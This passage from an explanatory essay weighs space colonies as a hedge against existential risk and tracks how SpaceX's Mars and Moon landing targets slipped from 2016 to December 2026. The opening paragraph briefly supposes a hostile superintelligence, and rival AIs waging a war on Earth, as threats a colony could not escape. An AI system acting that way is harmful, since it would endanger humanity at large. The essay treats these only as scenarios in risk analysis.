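Critics of escaping Earth are right if most of the risk comes from AI or from machines that can cross space, or if the danger will peak within a few decades. A colony would then be within reach of the threat or come too late. A colony would be unnecessary after a benign singularity and no protection against a hostile one, but it would still have some value, mainly if no singularity happens or if rival AIs fight a war that stays on Earth.

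On present evidence, the critics have the better case about what to fund first, because prevention addresses the largest risk in Ord's estimate and refuges on Earth could protect people against much of the remaining risk within years. Supporters are more persuasive about the long run, since no refuge on Earth can protect people from a threat that permanently ruins the whole planet. A modest settlement programme that pays for itself is compatible with both positions, but a crash programme to get people to Mars before superintelligence arrives is much harder to defend.

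### SpaceX's plans in late 2026

Starship had reached orbit by October 2026, ten years after Musk unveiled his plans for it. *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (Jones, 2026) reports that the rocket still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars.

Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026) reports that in December Musk hoped for a first landing on Mars in five or six years, without a crew for safety reasons. This continued a long series of delays. Kelvey's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* records the targets Musk set in 2016 and 2017. In August 2025, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship Mars rocket after Flight 10 success?* reported that SpaceX was aiming for 2026. As late as July 2026, Musk wanted to send the first supplies to Mars by the end of the year, according to TMTPost's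 *马斯克绘太空蓝图* (2026).

| When the target was current | Target for Mars |
|---|---|
| 2016 | A Dragon capsule lands in 2018 |
| 2017 | Starship lands in 2022 |
| August 2025 | First uncrewed Starships fly in 2026 |
| July 2026 | First cargo leaves by the end of 2026, and people go within five years |
| December 2026 | Starship lands without a crew in 2031 or 2032 |

Over ten years, the target date for the first landing moved back by 13 or 14 years. The lunar schedule has slipped as well. In February 2026, Hi-News's *Илон Маск отказался от Марса* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that SpaceX was aiming for an uncrewed lunar landing in March 2027. 凤凰网 reports that by December Musk hoped to make that landing in 2028 and thought there was a good chance of landing people before the end of that year.

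These dates are all for landings, and a colony that could survive the loss of Earth would come decades later at best. Meanwhile, the same rockets could serve more modest purposes, such as carrying archives to the Moon or reaching a dangerous asteroid in time to deflect it.
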